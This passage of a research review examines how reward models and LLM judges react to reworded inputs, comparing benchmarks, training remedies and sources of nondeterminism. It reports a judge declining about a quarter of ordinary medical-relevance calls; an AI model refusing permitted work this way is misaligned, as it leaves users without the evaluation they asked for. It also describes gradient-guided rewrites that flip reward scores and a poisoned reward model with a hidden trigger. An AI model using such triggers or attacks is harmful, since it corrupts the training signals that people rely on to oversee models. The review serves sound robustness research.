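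Wu and colleagues discarded back-translations and several other changed texts if they scored below 0.7 on an automatic measure of similarity, and they inspected some texts by hand. Some of their own examples still change the meaning. One prompt asks for two animal species that live in the ocean, and the better response is "Dolphin and shark." Conversion to speech and back turns this into "Dolphin in Shark", which no longer answers the question. Translation turns the request into a statement that "it names" two species. The cipher tests have a different problem, because they measure whether a model can decode the prompt at all. In the version with a shift of two letters, the explanation printed in the paper gives the shift as 13. Zang and colleagues describe their changed responses as equivalent in meaning, but their discussion of the results says that synonyms and translation, the two perturbations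 that caused the most failures, "alter the semantic core of the response".

Faulty paraphrases probably explain only part of the average 12-point drop in accuracy. Suppose a reward model is right 90% of the time, before and after paraphrasing, but the paraphrase reverses the correct preference in a share q of the pairs. The benchmark keeps the original labels, so measured accuracy becomes 0.9(1 − q) + 0.1q, or 0.9 − 0.8q. For reversals alone to produce the 12-point drop, q would have to be 15%, and even a small manual check should have revealed that many. Paraphrases can also lower measured accuracy without reversing the correct preference. If the losing response is only slightly worse, a paraphrase that blurs the difference leaves the pair close to a tie, and a change in the model's preference is then hardly an error.

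To settle the matter, people would have to compare the changed responses without seeing the originals. They would also have to judge some original pairs twice, because people don't always repeat their choices either. Only flips in excess of the human ones would count against the reward model.

Paraphrases can also stay too close to the original. *DARC* (2026) points out that a rewrite that keeps the style may also keep the feature that a reward model overvalues, such as length, formatting or an apologetic tone. Wu and colleagues instructed their paraphrasing model to maintain the style. A reward model that overvalues flattery could pass such a test perfectly, because the paraphrase would still be flattering. *DARC* therefore adds targeted rewrites that remove these features, and reports better results in its stress tests than with style-preserving rewrites alone.

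### From an average drop to the worst case

Both studies try one version, or a few, of each text and report an average. That average is a poor guide to how easily someone could flip a preference by searching for the right change. Suppose a random paraphrase flips 12% of preferences. If the same 12% of pairs flip every time, trying ten paraphrases of each pair still flips only 12% of them. If every pair has an independent 12% chance of flipping with each paraphrase, at least one of the ten flips the preference in 72% of pairs. An experiment with one paraphrase per pair cannot distinguish these cases. Wu and colleagues did not tailor their changes to any particular model, and they expect that tailored changes would do more damage.

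*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) carries out such a search. It uses the reward model's gradients to guide up to 15 rounds of rewriting per text, and considers only pairs that the model initially ranked correctly. The search reversed preferences in newer reward models too. The paper also includes a model that other researchers had poisoned so that a hidden trigger changes its scores. The trigger reversed 92.5% of the preferences tested. Random paraphrases would almost never contain the trigger, so an average over them could look normal.

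However, a search for the rewrites that change the score most is more likely than random paraphrasing to select ones that accidentally changed the meaning. A high rate of reversals is therefore harder to interpret after a search than the same rate under random paraphrasing, unless someone checks the selected texts.

### Newer reward models

The ten models in reWordBench date from 2024, and reward models have improved a great deal since. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports an RM-Bench average of 64.7% for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, the model that lost 23 points when the maths formats were swapped. Its V2 successor, which starts from the same Llama model, averages 92.8%. On the hard items, in which the wrong response has the more elaborate style, accuracy rose from 49.3% to 86.5%, so the newer model is much less likely to prefer a worse response because of its formatting.

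The newer model is still sensitive to wording, so high accuracy on a benchmark is no evidence that this weakness has disappeared. Zang and colleagues tested both models, and the newer one lost confidence at least as consistently as its predecessor under most perturbations. The effect size went from 0.44 to 0.45 for synonyms, from 0.44 to 0.55 for translation and from 0.23 to 0.27 for typing errors. Effect sizes are relative to the spread of the differences, so the actual falls in confidence may have become smaller.

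Nobody appears to have repeated all of reWordBench on the reward models of 2026, though several newer benchmarks include a rewording test. *RMGAP* (2026) uses prompts that ask for a particular style of response, each phrased in three equivalent ways. Two Skywork V2 models with 8 billion parameters average 70.0% and 68.0% on this benchmark, against 64.7% for an older Skywork model. This gain is much smaller than the one on RM-Bench, but these figures measure accuracy, not how often a new phrasing flips a preference.

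The clearest contrary result comes from *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests how well reward models judge whether a response suits an individual user. A language model rewrote every response with different words and sentence structure, but the reward models' preferences persisted. This is compatible with the other studies if the benchmark's responses clearly differ in whether they meet the user's wishes, because rewording can reverse a small difference in reward without reversing a large one. Similarly, Wu and colleagues' standard model lost only 5.0 points from paraphrasing on the easier chat items.

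Models that judge more than text can also be very sensitive to phrasing. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tests models that watch a robot and judge whether it has carried out an instruction, and changes only the wording of the instruction. When the reworded instruction described the goal instead of the action, or the reverse, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 4 Scout changed their verdict between failure and success on more than half of all recordings. This is a bigger change than swapping in a synonym, and an action and its goal are not always equivalent. Models trained specifically as reward models were considerably more consistent than general-purpose ones, and larger size alone did not make a model robust.

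## What makes a reward model sensitive and which training reduces it

Rewording experiments record that a preference flips, but they don't locate the cause inside the reward model. The last step of the computation is simple enough to analyse exactly. With h for the transformer's output vector, or hidden state, w for the weights of the final layer, or head, and b for a constant, the score is

r = w · h + b

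If rewording changes the hidden state by Δh, the score changes by w · Δh, where w is the head's weight vector. This change is at most ‖w‖ · ‖Δh‖, so a score can be sensitive because the head has large weights or because the transformer produces a very different hidden state for the reworded text.

The length of w does not affect whether rewording a response flips a preference. The margin between responses A and B is w · (h_A − h_B), and dividing it by ‖w‖ gives the distance between their hidden states along w. Whether a paraphrase flips the preference depends on how far it moves a hidden state along w relative to that distance. Suppose the responses are 2 apart along w and a paraphrase moves one hidden state by 10. If the movement is in a random direction in 4,096 dimensions, it shifts the hidden state by only about 0.16 along w, and the preference holds. If it shifts the hidden state by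 more than 2 along w toward the other response's, the preference flips.

The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't train all differences equally. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, point out that the gradient a pair contributes to w has length

(1 − σ(m)) · ‖h_A − h_B‖

where A is the preferred response and m the margin. The first factor measures how wrong the model is, and the second how far apart the hidden states lie. A pair 20 apart therefore changes w ten times as strongly as a pair 2 apart, even if the model is equally wrong about both. Two programs that differ only in one bug lie close together, and Xie and colleagues found that the Reasoning part of RewardBench, which has many such pairs, produced the weakest updates. Their remedy divides each pair's loss by its distance, relative to a running average, and raised accuracy on Reasoning by over 5%. Harmless rewording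 can also be a small difference in hidden space, so the same remedy could in principle make scores more sensitive to wording.

### Dispersed hidden states and a sum-to-zero penalty

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, measured the head and the hidden states separately during training. In all four models they examined, the head started with a length of about 1 and ended within about 2% of that, but the distance between the hidden states of preferred and rejected responses kept growing and became more uneven, with a tail of very large values. The head hardly changes because its gradient is small. Early in training the hidden states lie close together, and later the margins m are large, which makes the factor 1 − σ(m) in the gradient small. Widening a margin always lowers the Bradley–Terry loss, so training keeps widening margins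 by moving the hidden states.

Hong and colleagues think over-optimisation comes mainly from wide variation in the norms (lengths) of a reward model's hidden states. They use "over-optimisation" to mean that the reward model keeps improving on its training data while its accuracy on new prompts or new kinds of response stagnates or falls. They also test reward hacking by a policy, which is a separate problem.

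Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, adds this term to the loss:

λ · (average of all scores in the batch)²

The penalty depends on the average score, so scores of +100 and −100 cancel out and incur no penalty, although the paper describes it as a penalty on extreme scores. The gradient printed in the paper is proportional to each response's own score, which matches a different penalty, the average of the squared scores. The first penalty mainly fixes the arbitrary zero point of the scores, whereas the second shrinks all scores and the margins between them. It is unclear from the equations which penalty produced the results.

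Hong and colleagues tested the remedy by training reward models on 51,200 comparisons from another reward model, ArmoRM, whose preferences they treated as the true ones. The table shows how closely the trained models' rankings agree with ArmoRM's (Kendall's τ, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) on new prompts answered by language models whose responses were not in the training data.

| Base model | Standard loss | Sum-to-zero penalty | Loss that pushes scores further apart | Normalised margin |
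|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.507 | 0.521 | 0.494 | 0.449 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.557 | 0.557 | 0.520 | 0.451 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.609 | 0.631 | 0.585 | 0.551 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.587 | 0.611 | 0.556 | 0.528 |

The penalty improved agreement modestly in three of the four models. Pushing scores further apart made every model worse, as the hypothesis predicts. Normalising the margin by the size of the two scores performed worst. This method caps the preference probability at 0.80, so a hard limit does not solve the problem.

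The evidence that norms in particular are the cause is weaker. The norms that Hong and colleagues plot all lie between 174 and 186 for the larger Qwen model and between 90 and 93 for the larger Llama model. If the direction of the hidden state stays fixed, increasing its norm by 2% changes the score by only 2%. Unless individual responses vary far more than the plotted values, most differences in score must come from the hidden state's direction, and uneven norms may result from something else.

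A test on RM-Bench is more informative about sensitivity to style. The better response has the more elaborate style on its easy items but not on its hard ones, so a reward model that ignored style would be equally accurate on both. Hong and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter models with three values of λ and compared them with a published Skywork model trained on the same data without the penalty.

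| λ | Hard items | Easy items | Gap (points) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8% | 88.4% | 40.6 | 70.1% |
| 0.0001 | 47.9% | 87.4% | 39.5 | 69.9% |
| 0.001 | 52.1% | 85.0% | 32.9 | 70.2% |
| 0.01 | 55.7% | 81.9% | 26.2 | 70.0% |

The penalty reduced the influence of style by about a third without changing overall accuracy. It therefore did more than shrink the scores, since multiplying every score by the same factor would change none of these figures. Accuracy improved on hard items but fell on easy ones, which is acceptable if the standard model was often right on the easy items only because of style.

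Hong and colleagues also trained language models with both kinds of reward model. The score from ArmoRM, which served as the gold reward, kept rising under the penalised reward model but stalled in the second half of training under the standard one. In a larger experiment, the policy trained with the penalised model wrote responses 39% shorter than those from the policy trained with the standard model. Its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark judged by GPT-4, was 9.02%, against 8.41% for the other policy. The abstract reports this as a 7% increase, but on 805 prompts a difference of 0.6 percentage points may well be chance.

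Training can also limit margins directly. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) adds a KL penalty that keeps the best-fitting preference probability strictly between 0 and 1, so margins cannot grow indefinitely. Such a limit applies whether a margin comes from a factual error or from formatting.

### Finding and suppressing unstable features

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* looks in the middle layers of the network for the source of preference flips. It calls a reward model unstable on a pair of responses if some change reverses the model's preference while keeping the responses' content and the human preference the same. Finding one such change proves instability, but failing to find one doesn't prove stability. The study used guided rewording, a trigger planted in a poisoned model, and added phrases that praise or criticise a response.

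A single entry of a hidden state usually takes part in representing many different things, which makes it hard to tell what has changed. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that re-expresses the hidden state as a combination of a few features out of a large set, here 16,384. It first computes

z = ReLU(W_e h + b_e)

where most entries of z are zero, and then reconstructs h as a weighted sum of the active features. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total activation, which keeps the number of active features small. Individual features often correspond to recognisable concepts.

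The study averaged the features over each response's tokens, took the absolute difference between the two responses, and trained a small classifier to separate original pairs from altered pairs with a flipped preference. It trained a second classifier the same way on ordinary hidden states. On Anthropic's dialogue data, with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B as the reward model, the classifiers' accuracies were as follows (chance is 50%).

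| Altered pairs | Raw hidden states | Sparse features |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded, same rewriter as in training | 50.9% | 94.6% |
| Reworded by a different language model | 53.5% | 72.5% |
| Added phrases, same as in training | 68.9% | 93.9% |
| Added phrases, new wording | 54.9% | 83.1% |

Sparse features make altered pairs easier to detect, but the preference had flipped in every altered pair in the comparison. Without reworded pairs whose preference stayed the same, one can't tell whether the classifier detects flips or any text that a language model has rewritten. Its lower accuracy with a different rewriter suggests that it relies partly on the rewriter's style.

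The comparison also favours the sparse features for a reason unrelated to sparsity. If an entry is +1 at one token and −1 at the next, the two values average to zero and the information is lost. The autoencoder applies ReLU at each token before averaging, so separate features can record both values. The study's additional baselines, a linear classifier and one based on principal components, don't remove this advantage. A fairer comparison would use the same number of random ReLU features, averaged in the same way.

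The study then tried two corrections that leave the reward model's weights unchanged. Feature steering finds the 200 features whose activation rises most in altered texts and sets them to nearly zero. Residual correction computes a learned term c(x, y) from all the features and adds it to the score. This term is trained to restore the right order in altered pairs, with a penalty for any correction to the original pairs. The next table shows the results for the same Skywork model, which initially ranked every original pair correctly and every altered pair incorrectly. RewardBench 2 is a general benchmark on which the uncorrected model scores 87.0%.

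| Altered pairs | Correction | Flips repaired | Original preferences lost | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded | steering | 29.5% | 14.2% | 81.4% |
| Reworded | residual | 20.5% | 6.2% | 87.1% |
| Added phrases | steering | 25.2% | 16.1% | 81.3% |
| Added phrases | residual | 81.3% | 3.9% | 86.4% |

Residual correction works well against added phrases, and it still repaired 68.7% of flips when the phrases had new wording. Its value against rewording is doubtful. On pairs like these, it raises accuracy only if versions that flip the preference make up more than about 23% of the input, because otherwise it loses more preferences than it repairs.

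Steering is less selective. In the poisoned model, suppressing the chosen features repaired 95.1% of the flips caused by the trigger, compared with 14.1% for 200 random features, so the chosen features do respond to the trigger. For flips caused by rewording, suppressing the chosen features repaired 35.4% and suppressing random ones repaired 34.8%, which undermines the claim that the chosen features cause these flips. Steering also replaces the hidden state with the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction, which may account for part of its effect and part of the resulting loss of accuracy. That loss can be severe, as in a 4-billion-parameter Skywork model whose accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 83.0% to 59.6%.

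### Training on changes that should and should not matter

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, intervene earlier, in the training data. Their method, Crome, first asks a language model which attributes, such as factual accuracy or relevance, determine the quality of an answer to a given question. The language model then rewrites answers to improve or worsen one attribute at a time. Each rewrite and its original form a new training pair, in which the version that is better on that attribute is labelled as preferred.

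These pairs teach the reward model what should matter. To teach it what should not, Crome takes two answers, places them under an unrelated question and labels them a tie. Suppose one answer about ocean animals is long and has headings, while the other is a single line. As replies to a question about mortgage rates both are useless, so the length and the headings should earn nothing. For a tied pair with margin m the loss is

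−½ [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)]

which has its minimum of 0.69 at m = 0 and rises to 1.13 at a margin of 2.0 in either direction. The ordinary loss therefore widens margins where quality differs, and the tie loss narrows them where it doesn't.

Of the training methods discussed here, Crome is most explicitly designed to reduce sensitivity only to irrelevant changes. How well it works depends on the rewrites, because a language model asked to make an answer clearer may also make it longer, which could teach the reward model to favour length. Crome counters this by reusing the rewritten pairs as ties under unrelated questions.

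Srivastava and colleagues tested the method on RewardBench and on their own reconstruction of reWordBench, whose data were not yet public. They compared it with a standard reward model and with RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons. With Gemma-2-9B as the base model and an openly available language model as the rewriter, the average accuracies were:

| Method | RewardBench | reWordBench | Drop (points) |
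|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80.6% | 60.0% | 20.6 |
| RRM | 82.5% | 64.7% | 17.8 |
| Crome | 85.2% | 67.9% | 17.3 |

Crome is the most accurate on altered inputs, but mostly because it is more accurate in general. It leads RRM by 3.2 points on reWordBench, but it already leads by 2.6 points on the original items. With Gemini 2.0 Flash as the rewriter, Crome beat the other methods on 21 of 23 kinds of change. Its accuracy still fell by 19.78% relative to the original items, compared with 21.54% for RRM, so most of the sensitivity remains.

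Crome loses a little accuracy in some categories. In the Bradley–Terry version of the Gemma-2-9B model, it scored 3.3 points lower than RRM on Chat Hard and 0.9 lower on Chat, but it scored 84.1% on Safety, compared with 73.1% for RRM. It scored below the standard model only on Chat, by 1.0 point.

The choice of tied pairs also affects the results, though every kind that Srivastava and colleagues tried improved on training without ties. Ties made with unrelated questions gave the highest accuracy on RewardBench. Rewriting the worse answer to match the better one's content, while keeping the worse answer's style, gave the best results on reWordBench. Srivastava and colleagues also tried ties between an answer and its paraphrase, which is similar to the paraphrase penalty of Wu and colleagues. They consider paraphrases less suitable because they may accidentally change the content and don't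 vary style as real responses do.

*Patterning in Practice* has a similar aim but reweights existing training pairs instead of writing new text. It estimates how giving each pair more weight would change the reward model's loss on the different parts of RM-Bench, solves for the weights that should reduce reliance on surface cues, and retrains the model with them. The dataset presumably must already contain enough pairs in which the surface cue points to the worse response.

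### Penalising jumps between adjacent tokens

A reward model can produce a score after every token of a response, although standard training uses only the last one. The earlier scores are close to noise. When Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, compared the scores halfway through each response, a standard model based on Llama 3.1 8B picked the better response only 51.1% of the time. Nikulkov's method trains each intermediate score to predict the final one. Let r_k be the score after token k and r_K the final score. The method adds two penalties to the Bradley–Terry loss:

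Σ (r_(k−1) − r_k)² and Σ (r_k − r_K)²

The first penalises jumps in score between adjacent tokens, and the second penalises each intermediate score's distance from the final score. In both, training treats the later score as a fixed target and adjusts only the earlier one. The ideal intermediate score is then the expected final score given the text so far.

| Base model | Mean squared jump, standard → penalised | Accuracy halfway, standard → penalised | Final accuracy, standard → penalised |
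|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 5.35 → 0.64 | 48.0% → 63.5% | 83.9% → 84.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 8.12 → 0.26 | 50.4% → 78.1% | 90.3% → 89.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.18 → 0.06 | 51.1% → 84.7% | 92.6% → 92.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.99 → 0.01 | 60.1% → 88.9% | 93.5% → 93.6% |

The first penalty applies to every token, including informative ones, so it also discourages justified jumps in the score. Nikulkov accepts this and relies on a suitable weight for the penalty. In one example, a response lists the Fibonacci numbers but has 10 in place of 8. The penalised model's score still falls sharply at the mistake, while the standard model's score fluctuates throughout. The smaller jumps alone are weak evidence that the intermediate scores have become meaningful, since halving all scores would also divide the squared jumps by four. The gain in accuracy halfway through a response is better evidence because it doesn't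 depend on the scale of the scores.

None of this makes the final score less sensitive to rewording. The score for one wording could rise smoothly to 3.0 and the score for another to 1.0, with small penalties for both. The final score is the target, so the penalties affect it only indirectly, through weights it shares with the earlier scores. That may also be why the method reduces final accuracy so little.

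### Lipschitz regularisation in goal-directed tasks

A penalty on the ratio of output change to input change needs a meaningful distance between inputs, which some control tasks provide. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (Koussios, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies reward models that compare an image of the scene with a written goal and return their similarity as the reward. One of the tasks is MountainCar, in which a car in a valley must build momentum to climb a hill. The simulator describes each state in numbers, and Koussios and colleagues assume that nearby states deserve similar rewards.

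For every two states i and j in a short stretch of the car's path, their reward Lipschitz regularisation adds

(|r̃_i − r̃_j| / ‖s̃_i − s̃_j‖ − 1)²

to the loss, apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero. The tilde means that they have divided each reward, and each entry of a state, by its average over the stretch. If two normalised states differ by 0.1 and the normalised rewards by 0.3, the ratio is 3 and the penalty is 4. If the rewards don't differ at all, the ratio is 0 and the penalty is 1.

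Despite its name, the method pulls the ratio towards 1 from both sides instead of only capping the slope. It therefore reduces spikes and also makes the reward more sensitive where it is too flat, which avoids the trivial solution of a constant reward. In numerical analysis terms, the target is roughly a relative condition number of 1, and like that number it depends on the zero point of the rewards. The penalty treats every change of state as relevant in proportion to its size, so it doesn't separate relevant changes from irrelevant ones.

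In MountainCar, where this was the only regularisation used, the EPIC distance between the learned and true reward functions fell from 0.311 to 0.233. EPIC ignores differences that don't affect the best behaviour, and a distance of 0 means that the two functions are equivalent. The regularisation therefore didn't visibly reduce the reward model's quality, although EPIC measures closeness to the true reward, not accuracy on pairs. Koussios and colleagues had first trained the model on the true reward until it could partly solve the task, so the result applies to refining a reward model that is already usable.

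They did not use the method on two robotic tasks, reaching for a target and turning a cube in a robot hand, because the distance between states in these tasks is a poor guide to the difference in reward. The same is true of text. For the robotic tasks they used a loss that compares images directly, training the model to give similar rewards to images that should count as equal and different rewards to images that should not. The EPIC distance fell from 0.344 to 0.313 for reaching and from 0.296 to 0.261 for the cube. Like Crome, this loss needs no general measure of distance between inputs, but someone has to specify in advance which changes matter.

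## Experiments that repeat and reword the question put to LLM judges

Suppose an LLM judge rates a summary 4 out of 5, then rates it 3 after someone rewords the instructions. The new wording may have caused the change, but the judge might also have given a 3 if it had received the original instructions again. Experiments on judges therefore first have to measure repeat agreement, which is how often a judge returns the same verdict for the same prompt. Only disagreement beyond what repetition alone produces counts as an effect of the wording. Variation between repeats is much less of a problem for reward models, which return the same score for the same text apart from rounding.

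### Why identical prompts get different verdicts

The main source of noise is usually sampling. A language model computes a probability for every next token, and the software then picks one. At a temperature of 1 it picks at random according to those probabilities, and at a temperature of 0 it always takes the most probable token. If a judge gives "A" a probability of 0.8 and "B" a probability of 0.2, two runs agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time at temperature 1 and should always agree at temperature 0.

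In practice they sometimes don't, because computers round after every addition, so the order of addition affects the result. With three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, but 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes that the worst-case error grows with the number of terms and the condition number of the sum. The condition number is the sum of the terms' absolute values divided by the absolute value of the result, so rounding matters most when large terms nearly cancel.

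The order of the additions can depend on other people's requests, because a server processes several requests together in a batch and graphics processors split up their sums differently for different batch sizes (*LLM-42*, 2026). The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different numbers when the server is busy than when it is quiet. According to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), researchers at Thinking Machines Lab identified this in 2025 as the main source of variation at temperature 0. They also published replacement routines whose results do not depend on the batch. Results can also vary between runs with identical batches, but *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) describes the usual cause as uncommon in current language-model inference.

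Mixture-of-experts models can depend on the batch in another way. They send each token through only some parts of the network, and other requests can influence which parts (*DiFR*, 2025). Fixing the random seed removes the sampling noise but not these numerical differences (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026).

Rounding differences matter only when the top options are nearly tied, as in the next-token experiment by Islam and colleagues. Once one token changes, the rest of the text may diverge, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out. A judge that writes out its reasoning before the verdict is presumably more sensitive to rounding, since a near-tie can occur at any of hundreds of tokens.

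Reward models can also give different results on the same data. A user of the RewardBench software found that one model's accuracy was 42.9%, 47.6% or 48.0%, depending on whether the software processed one, two or three examples at a time. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* attributed such differences to software faults as well as rounding. In one case, five copies of the same text in a single batch received scores between −2.74 and −1.98. For the model the user had tested, two changes to how the software prepared the text reduced the spread in accuracy to about 1.4 percentage points.

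Interconnects reported that, between batch sizes of 1 and 20, accuracy rose from 76.4% to 77.6% for a reward model with an average margin of 2.6, and from 59.0% to 60.0% for one with an average margin of 0.8. These figures don't show that models with smaller average margins are more sensitive to this noise, as the article suggested. The number of pairs close to a tie probably matters more, and the average margin doesn't show how many there are.

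### How often judges repeat themselves

Judges repeat their verdicts much more consistently at low temperature. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier studies in which judges returned the same verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), 94% of Claude Haiku 4.5's scores were identical across three runs at temperature 0.

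Such noise matters less to someone who averages many verdicts than to someone who relies on a single one. *ListQA* (2026) had GPT-OSS-120B score 9,045 answers from each of three models five times, at temperature 0.7. Between 86% and 90% of the answers received the same score all five times. Each model's average, on a scale from 0 to 1, moved by at most 0.0017, because errors in individual scores largely cancelled out.

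In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini chose 50 times between two responses of similar quality for each of 29 questions. At temperature 1, the flip rate, which is the share of trials that do not produce the most common verdict, averaged 13.3% for one judge and 13.9% for the other. The medians were only 4% and 6%, so a minority of questions caused most of the instability. This makes repeated voting less effective than the average suggests. If every question had a flip rate of 14%, the majority of three votes would match the usual verdict about 95% of the time, but Yagubyan needed eleven votes to reach that level.

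At temperature 0, the average flip rates fell to 2.8% and 7.9%, though one question still had a rate of 50%. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to floating-point and batch effects. But the order of the two responses varied at random between trials, apparently at temperature 0 too, so the prompts were not identical. A deterministic judge that always picks the first response would also have a flip rate of about 50%. The flip rates therefore mix repeat noise with position effects and can't show how often a judge agrees with itself on an identical prompt.

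Other evidence suggests that sampling isn't the only cause of inconsistent choices. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured how unstable two Qwen3 models' choices were for a given pair of responses. The smaller model's instability score on the easier of two datasets stayed between 0.123 and 0.133 as the temperature rose from 0.1 to 0.9.

### Subtracting the noise

Bellibatlu (2026), in *JudgeSense*, builds the repeat test into the rewording experiment. The benchmark has 880 items in four tasks:

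- 250 statements to mark as factually correct or not
- 250 summaries to rate for coherence from 1 to 5
- 250 pairs of passages, of which the judge picks the one more relevant to a medical search query
- 130 pairs of chatbot responses, of which the judge picks the better one

Each task has five wordings of the instruction. For coherence, one begins "Rate the coherence of this text" and another begins "Score this text's coherence". The judge sees each item with two of the wordings and answers each twice. Bellibatlu tested 25 judges from eight vendors through six providers, running all but one judge at temperature 0.

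The Judge Sensitivity Score (JSS) is the share of items that receive the same verdict under both wordings. The corrected score subtracts repeat agreement, JSS_rep:

ΔJSS = JSS − JSS_rep

Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 79.2% of the summaries the same coherence rating under both wordings, and 99.8% the same rating when given an identical prompt again. Its ΔJSS is 0.792 − 0.998 = −0.206, so the change in wording accounts for nearly all of the differences between its ratings under the two wordings.

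It helps to write the score in terms of probabilities. For one item, let p_k be the probability that the judge gives verdict k under the first wording, and q_k the probability under the second. Answers to different wordings agree with probability Σ p_k q_k. Two answers to the same wording agree with probability Σ p_k² or Σ q_k², and repeat agreement is the average of the two. The difference is

ΔJSS = −½ Σ (p_k − q_k)²

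Suppose a judge rates a summary 4 with probability 0.9 and 3 with probability 0.1, and the new wording changes these probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4. Agreement across wordings is 0.9 · 0.6 + 0.1 · 0.4 = 0.58. Repeat agreement is 0.82 under the first wording and 0.52 under the second, or 0.67 on average, so ΔJSS is 0.58 − 0.67 = −0.09.

According to this formula, the expected ΔJSS is never positive, and it is zero only if both wordings produce exactly the same probabilities. Showing that the loss differs from zero is therefore hardly informative. Bellibatlu instead tests whether the loss exceeds 0.02, a threshold chosen after the first judge's results were available.

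Noise also pulls ΔJSS towards zero. If a judge always answers 4 under one wording and 3 under the other, ΔJSS is −1. If it instead answers 4 with probability 0.7 and 3 with probability 0.3, and the new wording swaps these probabilities, the more likely rating still changes but ΔJSS is only −0.16. A value near zero can come from a stable judge or a very noisy one. Bellibatlu therefore doesn't interpret a judge's results on a task where its repeat agreement is below 0.90. This excludes 11 of 98 results. Two more are missing because the money for the calls ran out.

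A further test with Claude Haiku 4.5 shows that the difference can be misleading on its own. Bellibatlu ran the model in an agent harness, software that sent it items in batches of fifty and did not let the user set the temperature. On coherence, agreement across wordings fell from 0.792 to 0.560, but repeat agreement fell further, from 0.998 to 0.684. ΔJSS therefore shrank from −0.206 to −0.124, although the judge had become much less consistent.

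### What rewording costs

The table gives the average ΔJSS for each task, with two intervals. The first comes from resampling the source documents and questions. It seems to include some results below the 0.90 bar, since its centre differs slightly from the average. The second uses the study's standard errors, with vendors rather than judges treated as independent.

| Task | Judges | Average ΔJSS | 95% interval, resampled sources | 95% interval, clustered by vendor |
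|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence (1 to 5) | 19 | −0.181 | −0.191 to −0.167 | −0.25 to −0.11 |
| Factuality (yes or no) | 24 | −0.057 | −0.067 to −0.049 | −0.09 to −0.03 |
| Preference (A or B) | 20 | −0.045 | −0.066 to −0.040 | −0.07 to −0.02 |
| Relevance (A or B) | 24 | −0.034 | −0.046 to −0.030 | −0.06 to −0.01 |

Clustering by vendor matters because judges from one vendor often share training data and methods. Treating judges such as the three sizes of Qwen3 as independent evidence about language models in general makes the standard errors too small by a factor of 1.4 to 1.6. Without clustering, the evidence supports a loss above 0.02 on all four tasks, but with clustering it does so only for coherence and factuality, not for preference or relevance. Preference is a close case because, if the true loss were 0.02, an average at least as large as the one observed would occur about 4% of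 the time, which rises to about 8% after correcting for four tests.

Judging by the two intervals, the same 25 judges would very probably lose more than 0.02 on new texts of the same kind, but models from vendors outside the set, such as OpenAI, might not. In an earlier version of the study, Bellibatlu used three judges, all from Anthropic, and concluded that the task matters more than the choice of judge. With 25 judges the two matter about equally, and Bellibatlu withdrew the claim.

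Coherence ratings are the least stable, largely because there are five possible answers. When Bellibatlu merged ratings of 4 and 5 into "high" and the rest into "low", the average loss fell from 0.181 to 0.074. This brought it from three times the loss on factuality down to about 1.3 times. Most of the changed ratings also moved by only one point. But two-way answers can hide instability. At temperature 0, a judge whose probability of answering "yes" falls from 0.99 to 0.60 still answers "yes" every time.

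Losses on coherence ranged from 0.062 for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 0.332 for Llama 3.1 8B. Gemini's repeat agreement was 0.902, barely above the threshold, so noise may account for part of its apparent stability. Larger models were not reliably more stable. In the Qwen3 family, losses on relevance were 0.032 for the 8B model, 0.004 for the 14B model and 0.036 for the 32B model.

Some judges also refuse to answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 24.7% of the calls about medical passages, while Claude Haiku 4.5 declined none. Bellibatlu leaves refusals out of the score but counts unreadable answers as disagreement. Leaving refusals out can hide an effect of wording, because rewording the question may change whether a judge answers.

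### A benchmark that produced its own result

The first version of *JudgeSense*, from April 2026, counted some consistent judgments as inconsistent. One of its five wordings of the factuality question asked whether the response contained errors, so "yes" meant the opposite of what it meant in the other four. A judge that kept the same opinion had to change its answer when given this wording. The reported result, that eight of nine judges changed their verdict on about 37% of the factuality pairs, includes these changes.

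The number fits this explanation. Four of the ten pairs of wordings include the reversed one, so a perfectly consistent judge would appear inconsistent on about 50 of the 125 items. GPT-4o-mini had checked whether the wordings in each pair asked for the same thing, and it rejected only six pairs. Removing those leaves 44 of 119, or 37%. When Bellibatlu corrected for the reversed wording, all eight judges were 100% consistent. Their nearly identical failure rates had been the clue, since eight differently trained models are unlikely to have failure rates within a fraction of a percentage point of each other.

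The first version made judges look too stable on the preference and relevance tasks. Eight judges answered "A" to every pair in both tasks, which gave them a perfect score. The current version shows each pair in both orders, and no judge answers "A" more than 60% of the time. Both versions tested several of the same models, so the earlier items probably caused the uniform answers.

The rebuilding introduced new errors. At one point the wordings alternated in step with the true and false statements, so the pair of wordings revealed the answer. A judge that said "yes" to everything would have appeared to react strongly to the wording. Bellibatlu found such errors by calculating the scores of rules that require no understanding. In the current version, three such rules each score between 48% and 54%: always answering "A", picking the longer text, and picking the text with more words from the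 query.
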